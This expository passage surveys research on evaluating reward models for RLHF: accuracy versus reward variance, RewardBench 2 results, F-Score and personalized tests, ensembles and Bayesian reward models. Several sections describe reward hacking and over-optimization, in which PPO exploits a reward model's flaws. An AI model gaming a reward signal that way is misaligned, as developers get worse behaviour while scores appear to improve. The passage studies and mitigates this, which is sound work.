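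In the simplest case, accuracy tells us how much of a gain in reward to believe. Suppose again that the reward is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out how accuracy then relates to the share of a reward gain that is a real gain in quality. (This is a different team from the one that studied misleading answers.) They solve their equations numerically, but the answer has a short form:

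real share of the gain = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of the gain | 10% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 90% |

When Wen, Lou and colleagues tested real reward models with best-of-n sampling, some with similar accuracy behaved very differently. The results also depended on which gold reward model they used as the standard. With one, true scores hardly fell as the selection got stronger, while with another they fell for nearly every reward model tested. If only accuracy mattered, raising it from 70% to 80% would nearly double the quality gained per point of reward.

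A reward model's accuracy can be misleading because the test pairs usually come from other models and may include nothing like the high-scoring responses that PPO moves the language model toward. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In Gans's example with three possible responses, the reward model ranked 92% of pairs correctly, yet strong optimization led to the worst response.

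### Similar results from very different reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, math and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They scored each tuned model by its average on nine standard benchmarks, where the starting model scored 54.1. They also used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling, but on a slightly different set of benchmarks, so the last two columns of the table aren't comparable with each other.

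| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, ordinary training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts from those in PPO | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

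The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the test, but the models tuned on them differed by only 1.2. The best tuned model, at 60.7, was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest test score. The correlation between the reward models' test scores and the tuned models' scores was about −0.26, so a higher test score didn't predict a better tuned model.

A model trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, so the common ceiling may come from the data or the starting model, which a better reward model can't change. The design may also hide some of the benefit of a more accurate reward model. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so their scores don't reflect how long training could continue before quality fell.

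More surprisingly, PPO with the Llama-based reward models improved the starting model by at most 2.3 points, even though these reward models had the highest test scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. Yet the two families are fairly closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training.

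Nobody has shown why this happens. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model family they were built on, which might play a part. The finding is also based on three reward models from one family and one starting model. It is still sensible for developers to follow the researchers' advice, which is to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

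### Can a less accurate reward model give better results?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and report that tuning with moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than tuning with the most accurate ones. They used PPO to tune three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies from 44% to 77%.

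The result is weaker than the title suggests, because only other reward models, and no people, judged the responses. For relevance, the judge was 69.6% accurate, while the most accurate reward model used in training was 69% accurate. For factuality, the figures were 77.8% and 77%. A judge barely more accurate than the reward model being tested can't establish which tuned model is better.

Chance could also produce this pattern. If a researcher tries 20 reward models and accuracy makes no difference, the most accurate one has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the best language model. The explanations also vary by task. Compared with the most accurate reward models, those that produced the best language models gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but steadier rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

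#### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

A stronger argument comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this with the reward variance, which for a prompt x and a language model π is:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

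Here y is a response drawn from π, r(x, y) is its reward, r̄(x) is the average reward of π's responses to x, and E is the average over those responses. The variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model is likely to write.

Suppose the starting model can give four responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Their true quality scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.5.

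| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Reward model 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 |

A simple training step changes each response's log-probability by its probability times its reward minus the average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With reward model 1, one step raises the probability of A from 25% to 25.2% and average quality from 1.5 to 1.506. With reward model 2, it raises them to 27.6% and 1.569. Reward model 2 improves average quality 11 times as much in one step, even though it is less accurate and wrongly favors C over B.

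Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 10 would fix the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores are widely spread overall but nearly equal for the responses written by the language model being trained. The same reward model can therefore work well for one starting model and poorly for another, which may be relevant to the Llama result.

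Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality. Their proof assumes exact calculations and tiny training steps, so they also ran experiments.

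In one experiment, researchers tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. They compared five ordinary reward models with one that ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did but gave scores that were closer together. The gold score rose much more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with the ordinary ones, whose accuracy on the starting model's responses was only 59% to 66%. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

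After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of the two. These correlations cover only six reward models, and one was designed to be accurate but slow, which largely explains the negative correlation with accuracy.

The advantage of a high-variance reward model can also be temporary. In longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner with ordinary reward models and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence. Variance seems to determine how quickly training changes the model, while accuracy has more to do with whether those changes improve its responses.

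Another of their experiments shows why a fast rise in reward can be a bad sign. They compared four public reward models with scores between 65.4 and 90.9 on the original RewardBench, an earlier test of the same kind. The lowest-scoring one had the highest reward variance for every starting model and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but the gold score didn't rise to match. A developer choosing among the four by their training curves would therefore have picked the least accurate one.

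### Evidence that better reward models help

Accuracy still matters. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some poor reward models on preference data with flipped labels, and these did harm. The worst scored 6.1, far below the 25 that guessing would give, and PPO with it cut the benchmark average from 54.1 to 38.0. Gao and colleagues' gold scores also rose with the size of the reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues measured the relationship more directly. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on every one with PPO and no KL penalty. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the tuned model had achieved:

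(gold score after tuning on the other reward model − starting gold score) / (gold score after tuning on the gold model − starting gold score)

If training directly on the gold model raises the gold score by 2.0 and training on another reward model raises it by 1.5, the measure is 0.75. Across the combinations, its rank correlation with accuracy on RewardBench was 0.61 (1 would mean that both gave the same order). For best-of-n sampling, the correlation was 0.75. The researchers call the link weak, but 0.61 is high enough to make accuracy useful for ruling out bad reward models. It is probably too low for choosing between two good ones. The reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from, so accuracy may be a worse predictor for reward models that differ in other ways.

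Testing the reward model on responses from the starting model instead of other models improved predictions of PPO results less than expected. The correlation with PPO results was 0.65 when the test pairs came from the starting model, 0.53 to 0.60 when they came from three other models, and 0.61 with RewardBench's original mixture. For best-of-n sampling, the original mixture predicted results better than the starting model's responses did.

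The quality of the compared responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive pairs compared one of the best responses with a middling one. This fits the idea that PPO shifts the model toward high-scoring responses, which are rare in an ordinary test. Developers can build such pairs by sampling many responses per prompt and having people rank them, though finding the best ones takes more labeling.

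### Newer attempts to predict the result

Some reward models now write an explanation before choosing between two responses, so researchers can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with almost equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, the models matched the human choice on 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs, respectively.

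The researchers used each reward model to tune Qwen3-8B with PPO. A response earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise. The reward climbed steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the average benchmark score kept improving, but with RRM-32B it collapsed.

RRM-32B had often been right for the wrong reasons. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user is upset about a bad presentation, and a reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. Among the correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the explanation failed this check 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% of the time for Qwen3-14B. The F-Score counts only verdicts that are correct for the right reason:

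RRM-32B: 74.7% × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 31%
Qwen3-14B: 74.1% × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 44%

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed the test pairs instead. Both responses in each pair are good in general, but one meets a particular user's needs and the other was written to ignore them. Human raters scored both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On meeting the user's needs, they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model picked the response that met the user's needs no more than 76% of the time in any subject area.

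The next table compares how well these measures predicted results after PPO. The figures for Lai and colleagues are ordinary correlations and the others are rank correlations.

| Measure | Correlation with result after PPO | Reward models | Who or what judged the tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | 0.61 | 10 | Gold reward models |
| Accuracy on three tests (Lai and colleagues) | 0.22 to 0.38 | About 7 | Benchmarks |
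| F-Score on the same three tests | 0.92 to 0.96 | About 7 | Benchmarks |
| Two earlier tests of personal preferences (Ma and colleagues) | 0.03 and 0.14 | 6 | Judge model |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.37 | 6 | Judge model |

The F-Score was tested on only seven reward models, so its impressive result is uncertain. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.99, and one of 0.37 has an interval of about −0.53 to 0.88. Two of the reward models had also been trained to give reasons that matched the references. The F-Score needs testing on reward models from other developers before anyone relies on it.

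Lai and colleagues show that training a reward model to give better reasons for its verdicts can help. With their 14-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average benchmark score from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 using a reward model of the same size trained only to give correct verdicts. The whole gain over the starting model came from three tests of general conversation, while scores in math, science, coding and precise instruction following all fell slightly.

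The evidence for Personalized RewardBench is much weaker. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.37 in either direction about half the time. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of pairs, but the comparison still includes only six reward models.

Their individual results are also a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone. They tuned a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) without a KL penalty. The least accurate of the six reward models produced the second-best tuned model, while two others left the model worse on average than before PPO.

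### Using several reward models

Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores instead of looking for one reliable model. The models usually start from different random seeds, so they should make somewhat different mistakes on unfamiliar text.

Suppose three reward models score an ordinary good response at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a strange one at 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. If the reward were the mean score, PPO would still favor the strange response, which averages 1.2 against 1.1. Using the lowest score instead would favor the good response, with a reward of 1.0 against 0.2. Another option is to subtract from the mean a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models.

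*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these cautious combinations in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, including runs in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles reduced over-optimization under PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the final score. A gold reward model scored the responses, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer them.

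An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. If they score the strange response at 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, it wins whether we take the mean or the minimum, and there is almost no disagreement to penalize. Averaging has the same limit. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the variance of the average error for k members is:

Var(shared) + Var(independent) / k

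When the two parts are equally large, five members remove 40% of the error variance, and no number of members can remove more than half.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only their fine-tuning differed, presumably because separate pretraining made their errors less similar. But even those ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's flaws, because all the members shared some flaws. Bai and colleagues had warned of this when they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data.

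Ensembles also take a lot of compute, since PPO has to run every member on every response. But they may have a benefit unrelated to errors. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining reward models makes it less likely that all the responses to a prompt will get nearly the same score.

### A Bayesian reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to try to get some of the benefits of an ensemble from a single model. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, then adds them up with positive or negative weights. Each number may mix a useful quality, such as correctness, with a superficial one, such as length.

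Their version replaces this list with a set of factors that can't be negative. The reward is:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ is how strongly a factor is present in this response, and each Φ is how much that factor counts in every response. The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ instead of a single value, so it can represent uncertainty about the reward. Training favors distributions that predict people's choices but penalizes those that stray from a prior, an initial assumption that favors values near zero, so a factor keeps its weight only if it explains enough of the choices.

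For example, if a response has factor strengths of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0, the reward is 2. If the third factor is heavy use of bullet points, PPO can't raise the reward by adding more of them, because that factor's weight is zero.

Duan and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces over-optimization. In principle, it should work best on accidental patterns in the preference data. It is less clear how it could remove a preference that labelers really have, because a factor for length, for example, would help predict their choices and so receive weight. Like ensembles, the method can reduce errors in learning from labels but can't detect when the labels themselves favor the wrong thing.
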